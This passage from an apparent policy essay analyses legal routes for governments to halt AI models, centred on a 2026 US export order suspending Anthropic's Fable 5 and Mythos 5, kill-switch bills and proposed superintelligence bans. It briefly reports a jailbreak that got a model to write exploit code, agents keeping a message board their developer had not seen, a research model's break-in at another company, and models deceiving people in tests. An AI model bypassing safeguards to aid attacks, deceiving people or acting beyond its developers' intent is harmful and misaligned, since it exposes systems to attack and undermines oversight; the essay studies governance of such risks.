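This fits a foreign model much better than an American one. A president could plausibly forbid American companies to pay a Chinese developer for access to its system. But if an American company trains a model in California and might lose control of it, the threat originates in the United States. Lawyers could point to the model's foreign customers, or to foreign spies who might steal it, but those arguments are about what foreigners might do with the model and have little bearing on a danger that comes from the model itself.

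IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a model and its answers arguably qualify. An existing emergency over foreign communications technology is no easier to use, because it concerns products imported from US adversaries.

### The steel mills and the tariffs

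In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. The mill owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure.

Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did let presidents seize property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The Supreme Court recorded that the government had found the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes, and had refused. A president facing an AI crisis could easily be tempted by Truman's argument about speed, but the Court rejected that argument during a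 war.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to presidential power. A president is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent, and at the "lowest ebb" when acting against what Congress wants. A president who seized a data centre today to prevent loss of control would probably be in the uncertain middle, because Congress has not decided the question. If Congress voted down a power to block dangerous models, a president who claimed it anyway would be in much the same position as Truman, so supporters of such a power take a small legal risk when they force a vote they might lose.

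The mills had been under government control for almost eight weeks when the Court ruled. That was very fast for a case of this importance but would be slow compared with a training run or a cyberattack.

The *Learning Resources* decision of 20 February 2026 limits emergency powers that Congress has granted. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The government had argued that judges should read emergency laws generously. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Jackson's line from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and required clear authorisation from Congress. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, and the remaining three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning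 of the statute was enough to decide the case. But Roberts pointed out that the Court had rejected a similar argument about an emergency law in 2023.

The tariff ruling leaves room for blocking AI. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that taxing differs in kind from the powers IEEPA lists, which include the powers to "block" and "prohibit". A president who banned payments to a foreign AI developer would therefore be using the statute much as earlier presidents had. To license every large training run in the United States under IEEPA, a president would have to identify the foreign threat and foreign property involved. The president would also be claiming a power over the national economy that nobody had found in the statute in almost 50 years.

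### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

The administration chose export law instead. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad, without a declared emergency. Two features make this system useful against a single company. The "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country. The bureau can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

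Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking and questions about dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to let the public use a model of this kind.

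Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The White House learned of the jailbreak. David Sacks, until recently its AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

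At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its older models running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

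Sacks and Anthropic disagreed sharply about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks as saying that it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow. The company said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

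Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account, though much of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It also reports that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. Lutnick's letter gave no technical findings to contradict this.

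Critics also suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request. Anthropic also had less reason than most companies to be surprised that officials took the danger seriously. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

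The administration eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others exploit them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
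- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for technology reaching someone who should not have it. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

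This looks much like a licence. A company may sell its product after satisfying officials that it is safe, but it accepts continuing duties and can lose permission later. However, no statute specified what Anthropic had to show, and the duties extend to models that did not yet exist.

### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing its legal basis. Lutnick relied mainly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the order required a licence for nearly every foreign national to use Fable 5, except lawful permanent residents of the United States, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. Lutnick also cited the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies.

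A more basic difficulty, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, is that the deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, and a person who uses Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The government's best reply is that a competitor can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version.

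The House seems to have shared these doubts. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote use. Rozenshtein still finds the authority plausible, partly because some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, although the letter restricted the models as a whole.

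Controls on the weights would have a stronger legal basis, but ordinary users wouldn't notice them because they never receive the weights. Anthropic's foreign researchers would lose access, and some of them might be the people best able to fix the problem.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used the models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit would have been hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally lets companies ask judges to overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A challenger has to argue instead that officials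 exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

### What the order had to do with misalignment

Officials issued the order because they feared that people would use Fable 5 to attack computers, and misalignment was not among their stated reasons. The model in Amazon's report did what its user asked, and the safeguards meant to stop it from complying failed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick on ensuring "alignment across the US Government", but he meant agreement between agencies.

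The order would also have worked poorly against a misaligned model, because export law controls who receives a technology but leaves Americans free to use it. Both models went offline completely only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. If AI developers follow that advice, the next order of this kind might leave the model running for more than 300 million people.

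Such an order also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in a month later. Export controls could have stopped OpenAI's foreign employees from working on the unreleased research model, but its American employees could have run the same test.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* nevertheless argues from the order that if governments will block a model because of its hacking abilities, they could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. This is a reasonable prediction about political will, but such a ban would need a different statute, because a company that lets its own AI improve its own models in its own data centre is not exporting anything.

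### Bills that would license or ban

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would let the government block AI models without borrowing a law from another field. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, reports that both would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

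The decision would therefore stay in the department that sent the June letter, but the regulator would have test results to consider before it refused permission. A company could challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress exempted the new regulator as it exempted export controls.

The two American proposals would have very different effects on misalignment. Approval before release would not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use. But evaluators working inside OpenAI might have seen the agents' message board in late May, when the company's staff first noticed it. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule also addresses misalignment more directly than anything in the June order, because it concerns what a model does against its developer's intentions.

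The European Union can already remove AI models from its market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can run its own tests on the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangers. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent among the risks it covers, so the Commission could cite misalignment directly as its reason for acting.

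Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk that affects the whole Union only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts and normally has a right to be heard before it is made, though the Commission can shorten or skip this step if the matter is urgent. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could again exclude a system like OpenAI's.

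European officials have already taken a chatbot offline under ordinary law. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, with immediate effect. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and more control over it. The authority acted as quickly as Lutnick did, but it published its reasons and specified what OpenAI had to change.

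Other bills target a kind of AI rather than particular models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill seeks to restrict the same technology. Under a ban, the legislature makes the main decision in advance, which leaves officials less room to favour one company over another. Evidence is harder to obtain, because nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before it is built. Enforcers therefore need either a forecast or a substitute measure, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A company accused of breaking the ban could defend itself in court. An American company could also argue that the statute was unconstitutional, but British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

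| | Who decides | On what evidence | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 12 June | Commerce secretary | A national security judgement, with no details in the letter | In court, on narrow grounds |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluation before release | In court, under the usual rules unless Congress changes them |
| SAFE AI Act draft | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations, including by officials inside the company | In court, under the usual rules unless Congress changes them |
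| EU AI Act | European Commission | Its own tests, documents from the developer and scientists' alerts | A hearing, usually beforehand, and then the EU courts |
| Ban on superintelligence | Legislature | A legal definition, with a forecast or a substitute such as FLOP | In court, as a defence or a constitutional challenge |

### Speed and standards

The first argument for using emergency law or export controls is speed. Lutnick's letter took full effect the evening it arrived. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Models may improve a great deal before then. The older statutes are also the only ones a president can use if Congress passes nothing.

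Secrecy also has some value, because publishing the details of a serious jailbreak tells attackers how to use it. And an informal order is easy to undo. Commerce lifted this one in less than three weeks, while a licensing agency might have needed months to reverse itself. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks said from the start that the administration hoped the problem would be fixed and the model back on sale "as soon as possible".

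These advantages depend on officials being right, and the June order gave nobody outside the government a way to check. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Just Security warns that without broader safety rules the department may have only one-off private directives to use, which leave the industry and the public unsure what the threat is. A company that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it, and has a strong incentive to seek good relations with the people in power. After Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, their company's partner lost its main product for 18 days, which may make other researchers hesitate to report flaws.

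The poor fit between the law and the danger also does practical harm. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers that an inspector can trace. An online service has none, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American hospitals and businesses. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, such an order would do little about a model that anyone can download.

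Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started writing the missing standard. Their draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique added nothing to what weaker models could already do, so it would have scored low on the first measure. A published standard would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June. But the companies would be writing the standard for their own products, and the draft does not measure whether a model pursues goals of its own.

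American aviation law shows that a licensing system can act quickly and still be subject to independent review. The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate by emergency order, and the airline must stop flying at once. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there really is an emergency. The board must rule on that within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had an independent ruling on the emergency by 19 June, eleven days before Commerce lifted the controls.

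## Which of these measures depend on treating misalignment as a threat to survival?

Some measures against AI make sense only if misaligned AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from people. Others could be justified on lesser grounds, just as aviation regulators can ground an airline immediately without claiming that the country's survival is at stake. The table applies the four questions about securitization to the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

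| Measure | Do supporters present misalignment as a threat to survival? | Does it set aside binding rules? | Would the case stand without that claim? | Has the audience that matters accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halt backed by force | Yes | Yes, at least against countries outside the treaty | Inspections might; air strikes would not | No government has adopted either draft |
| Sabotage under mutual deterrence | Partly, alongside fear of a rival's dominance | Yes, at least once it amounts to force | Yes, on fear of the rival | No government has announced it as policy |
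| Electromagnetic pulse or global internet shutdown | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody has asked |
| Data-centre shutdown powers (Britain's NC12) | Its sponsor comes close; the text does not | Not if Parliament grants them | Yes | The government refused |
| Mandated off-switches (AI Kill Switch Act) | Mostly not | Not if Congress passes the bill | Yes, with one exception | The bill is in committee |
| Export order of June 2026 | No | Arguably, by stretching export law | Yes, since officials never made the claim | Anthropic complied; no court ruled |
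| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Not if Congress passes the bill | A pause might; a permanent ban is much harder to defend | Congress has not passed it |

Armed enforcement of a treaty, the nuclear pulse and the global internet shutdown are the only measures that clearly both break binding rules and depend on treating misalignment as a threat to survival. No government has adopted any of them. A government did carry out the export order, but did not justify it by claiming that misalignment threatens survival.

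### Force against other countries

The central concern of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website is extinction. Its preamble warns of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The treaty defines ASI as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and it would deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

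If the worst an illegal training run could do were to black out a country for a month, governments would still have good reason to inspect large data centres and punish companies that hid them. They would hardly be justified in bombing a building in a country that had never joined the treaty. The cap on training would also be hard to defend, because it is lower than the computing used to train many models already in use, so its supporters have to argue from what a future model might do. Parts of the treaty could therefore be justified as ordinary arms control, but the cap and the armed enforcement depend on the claim that misaligned AI threatens human survival.

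Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, could apply even to a perfectly obedient AI, because such an AI could serve the "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter. The case for force against another country still relies heavily on a claim about survival, but the threat may be the rival government, and the attacker's own state may be what is in danger.

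Vermeer's RAND paper analyzes extraordinary measures such as nuclear pulses and internet shutdowns. Vermeer does not ask any government to use them, so the paper is not a securitizing move.

### Off-switches as product safety

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, does not mention extinction. Its supporters mostly talk about catastrophic harm, national security and trust in American products. Even Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, treats extinction as a separate issue. In the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he says the government must be able to shut down AIs that "threaten national security", and adds that the risk of human extinction needs "more work". Representative Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, says AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

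A duty to build an off-switch has many ordinary precedents. European law has long required emergency stops on most factory machinery, because machines can crush people. A power to order a shutdown has precedents too. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes had killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and did not require a claim that the nation's survival was at stake. The bill's trigger of ten deaths or $100 million in damage likewise does not require a threat to survival.

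The exception is the bill's broadest trigger, which covers an AI that pursues an unintended goal even if it harms nobody. A short suspension could still be a reasonable precaution, since regulators recall cars with faulty brakes before anyone dies. A shutdown lasting months would be much harder to defend, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security argued that the same behaviour could lead to something far worse.

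NC12, the British proposal for data-centre shutdowns, also covers less severe events than those its sponsor, Alex Sobel, has warned about. He told the Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike", according to ControlAI. Under the text from UK Parliament, however, an AI-assisted attack that closed hospitals for a week could be enough for a shutdown. Peers who called for a kill switch in September described it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*), which is closer to the language of insurance than of war.

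A legislator can vote for the American bill's off-switch without accepting the next step, so campaigners could not cite the bill's passage as proof that Congress believed in the danger of extinction. This is true even if the modest argument is a cover for larger aims, as a critic might suspect because Leahy calls the bill "a great step in the right direction" and plainly hopes for more.

### The June order

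Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the most abrupt of the measures in the table that governments have used, but it is poor evidence that officials have accepted the argument that misalignment threatens survival. They were worried about hackers and foreign access, so if the order treated anything as a threat to survival, it was people misusing the models. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", which supports the view that the order stretched existing rules.

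The order also shows that a government can take exceptional steps by private letter, so anyone who looks only for speeches about survival may miss such steps.

### A ban in ordinary legal form

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act openly present it as a matter of human survival. At the launch, they argued that "the future of humanity is at stake", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which closely resembles the definition in the draft treaty.

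Yet Sanders and Casar are asking for a statute, which Congress would debate, courts could review and a later Congress could repeal. Securitization usually takes an issue out of ordinary politics, but Sanders wants to bring this one in. Part of his complaint is that the decision has never been a political one. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he says that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

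Parts of the bill can be justified without claiming that AI threatens human survival. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need approval before releasing a system. Casar argues that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he objects that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". These are familiar arguments for regulating products, though a long pause would need a stronger justification than a short one.

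The permanent ban is the hardest to classify. Legislatures also ban technologies for reasons less serious than survival. In 2001 Britain made human reproductive cloning a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, mainly for ethical and medical reasons. But cloning people was not a large industry, and the public lost very little from the ban. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up whatever medicines and wealth such a system might produce. The sponsors also want prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", and compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such losses and penalties are difficult to justify without claiming that people could permanently lose control of their future.

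The bill's breadth makes this problem worse. According to the sponsors' summary, it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, although their earlier announcement referred to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. An AI that only matched people might be far from able to overthrow a government. Roll Call reports that the ban also covers "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

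That objection is strong because models have already deceived people in tests. Congress could narrow the definition to extremely dangerous systems, but the case for the ban would then depend even more on the survival claim. A ban passed by Congress would be legally ordinary, but the justification for its permanent part would still depend on that claim.

### Who has accepted what

An American ban would have to pass Congress and either avoid or survive a presidential veto. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' worry and backs the AI Kill Switch Act, but he did not endorse the ban. He told Roll Call that Congress needed "a more measured approach".

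At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". People can therefore believe that superintelligence matters enormously and still refuse the measure, if they think the danger is that someone else will build the technology first.

Support outside government is broader. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut AI down, a measure that is easier to accept than the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act at about the same time. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) infers that Sanders sees "an audience hungry for much more aggressive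 policymaking", though that audience cannot itself pass a law.

In Britain, supporters of a measure have to persuade the government in practice, because it usually controls the Commons. According to Hansard, in June 2026 MPs voted 258 to 151 against a clause that would only have had ministers keep a register of foreign powers threatening British networks. NC12 had little chance without ministers' support.

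Ministers have nevertheless come to accept AI as a particular risk to manage. In February one of them refused to single out AI in the bill's rules on reporting incidents and called the bill "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. But on 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

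Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that ministers refused a shutdown power because the same system might remain available abroad. This is an objection to the remedy and does not show that they think the danger is imaginary. Better evidence that a shutdown would work might change their minds.

Chinese official documents have described loss of control in stark terms since at least September 2024, when a national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Few Western governments had described the danger so bluntly in an official document. But the framework is guidance with no penalties, and it does not commit China to halting a training run. China's binding rules on AI, such as those on labelling generated content, mostly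 address other problems.

International declarations have the same weakness. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems of control among the causes. The signatories promised to cooperate, but none committed to stopping or inspecting anything. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was more specific, but it covered only one use of AI and included no way to verify compliance.

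A refusal to sign is also hard to interpret, because governments join or stay out for diplomatic reasons that may have little to do with misalignment. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to join a declaration in Paris that China signed, though that text said much less about catastrophe. An enforceable duty, such as admitting inspectors, would be a better sign of acceptance.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that governments may not need to start by claiming that humanity's survival is at stake. They point out that states first gave up biological weapons for national security reasons and only later negotiated a convention against them. Similarly, a government might restrict AI that threatens its own networks and then discover that its rivals want similar limits.

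This route is plausible for off-switches and incident reports, which help a country whatever other countries do. It is less promising for a halt, because a country that stops alone may lose its lead. Countries can also break an agreement in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons programme.

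### Objections to using the theory

People who fear extinction can fairly complain that "securitizing" sounds like an accusation. If the threat is real, it seems pointless to ask whether emergency measures would be allowed without it. Securitization theory doesn't show that the threat is imaginary.

The question is still useful in practice because it shows what evidence each measure needs. Someone who wants to bomb a data centre must show both that the danger is extreme and that the attack would reduce it, while someone who wants an off-switch can point to systems that have already broken into another company. If sceptics proved that superintelligence was 50 years away, they would defeat the case for air strikes today but leave the case for off-switches largely intact.

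Even a real threat to survival also does not automatically justify exceptions. A large enough asteroid could end civilisation, and in 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. NASA does this with telescopes and an annual budget. Supporters of emergency measures can answer that AI, unlike asteroids, becomes more dangerous every few months and that companies profit from building it. Their case therefore depends on urgency as well as the size of the danger.

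Another objection is that scholars developed the theory for speeches and for states, and states have rivals they can cast as threats. Humanity has no outside rival yet, though a misaligned superintelligence might become one if it is built. Companies also hold much of the power to act. In July, for example, OpenAI shut down its own research model without first persuading a parliament.

The questions about rules and justification still work fairly well here. A company that turns off its own product breaks no rule and needs no emergency claim. Lutnick's letter raises the same legal questions whether or not anyone made a speech, and scholars such as Balzacq and Basaran already study policy tools and routines as well as words. The question about the audience is harder to answer. If a British minister secretly ordered electricity companies to stop using an AI product, nobody outside could tell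 who had accepted the reasons.

The most damaging objection is that what counts as "extraordinary" depends on the law at the time. The European Commission can already order a general-purpose AI model off the market under a statute, while American officials had to rely on export law. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order that would previously have been improvised could become routine enforcement, even though the model and the danger were the same. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect securitization to make radical policies more acceptable to the public, so fear could lead to laws that later make a measure look normal.

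For this reason, any answer about binding rules must specify a date and a country. Whether the case for a measure holds without the survival claim is less likely to change, because passing a law does not change the reasons for it. If Congress enacted both the off-switch bill and the permanent ban, and strong evidence then emerged that superintelligence posed little danger, legislators would have good reason to repeal the ban but could sensibly keep the off-switch.

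## What are the dangers of governing AI by emergency, and can they be contained?

Governments often keep emergency powers long after the original danger has passed, even though legislatures can repeal them. They may also use those powers against critics, or act on a false alarm. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses "response risk" for the danger that attempts to prevent a global catastrophe will do more harm than good. The paper criticises scholars of human extinction and argues that their field depends too heavily on the values of a small and wealthy group. It proposes letting a much wider public judge which risks are worth taking. Using force against another country adds the danger of war, but most of the dangers below could follow from a government order carried out peacefully at home.

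### Powers that outlast their cause

The United States tried to solve this problem 50 years ago. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one President Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, according to Little in History.com. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

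US presidents routinely renew national emergencies. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended an emergency that began on 14 November 1979 for another year, on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". In September, President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calculated in about 2018 that declared emergencies had lasted 9.6 years on average over the previous four decades.

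Presidents also declare emergencies more often than they used to. Garrett (2025) counts 28 declarations between 1976 and 1999, 35 between 2000 and 2019, and 26 between 2020 and August 2025, a rise from just over one a year to more than four.

A defender of emergency powers can reply that a long emergency need not be abusive, since many of these declarations support sanctions on foreign governments and have little effect on daily life in the United States. But the Brennan Center worries that presidents use emergency law to carry out standard policy that ordinary law should govern, and a long halt to AI development would be policy of that kind. MIRI thinks a solution to misalignment could take several generations of researchers. If a president began a halt by declaring an emergency, successors would have to renew it every year for decades, so a halt that long needs a statute or a treaty, whatever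 its merits.

The Covid-19 pandemic provides broader evidence, because so many governments took emergency powers at once. Amanda Edgell and colleagues studied 144 countries in 2020 and found that restrictions on the media were the most common violation of democratic standards. Governments that committed more violations did not have lower death rates. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022. But Hungary's government ended its pandemic emergency that year only after declaring a new one over the war in Ukraine.

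An earlier study by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 found that they were 75% more likely to decline in democratic quality under a state of emergency. The states of emergency may not have caused all of the difference, since a war or an insurgency can damage a democracy by itself, but the result gives little reason to think emergency powers are harmless when a constitution provides for them.

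### Powers turned on opponents

Internet shutdowns show how governments use the ability to switch off a technology. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, from the campaign group Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016, only 28 countries had shutdowns. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026, and that seven countries, including the United States and Lithuania, were on the list for the first time.

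Not all of these shutdowns were attempts to silence opponents. Armed conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026), whose count includes blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts. But UNESCO says governments increasingly cut access during protests and elections (UN Geneva, 2026). Officials usually justify such orders as protecting public safety.

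An order to stop one AI model is much narrower than a blackout, since people can still use other models and talk to one another. But the two become more alike as more people get their news and advice from AI. A government that could suspend any large model could then pressure companies whose models gave answers it disliked.

The US government has already used a security power against an AI company during a public dispute with it. After clashing with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which lets officials exclude a supplier that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

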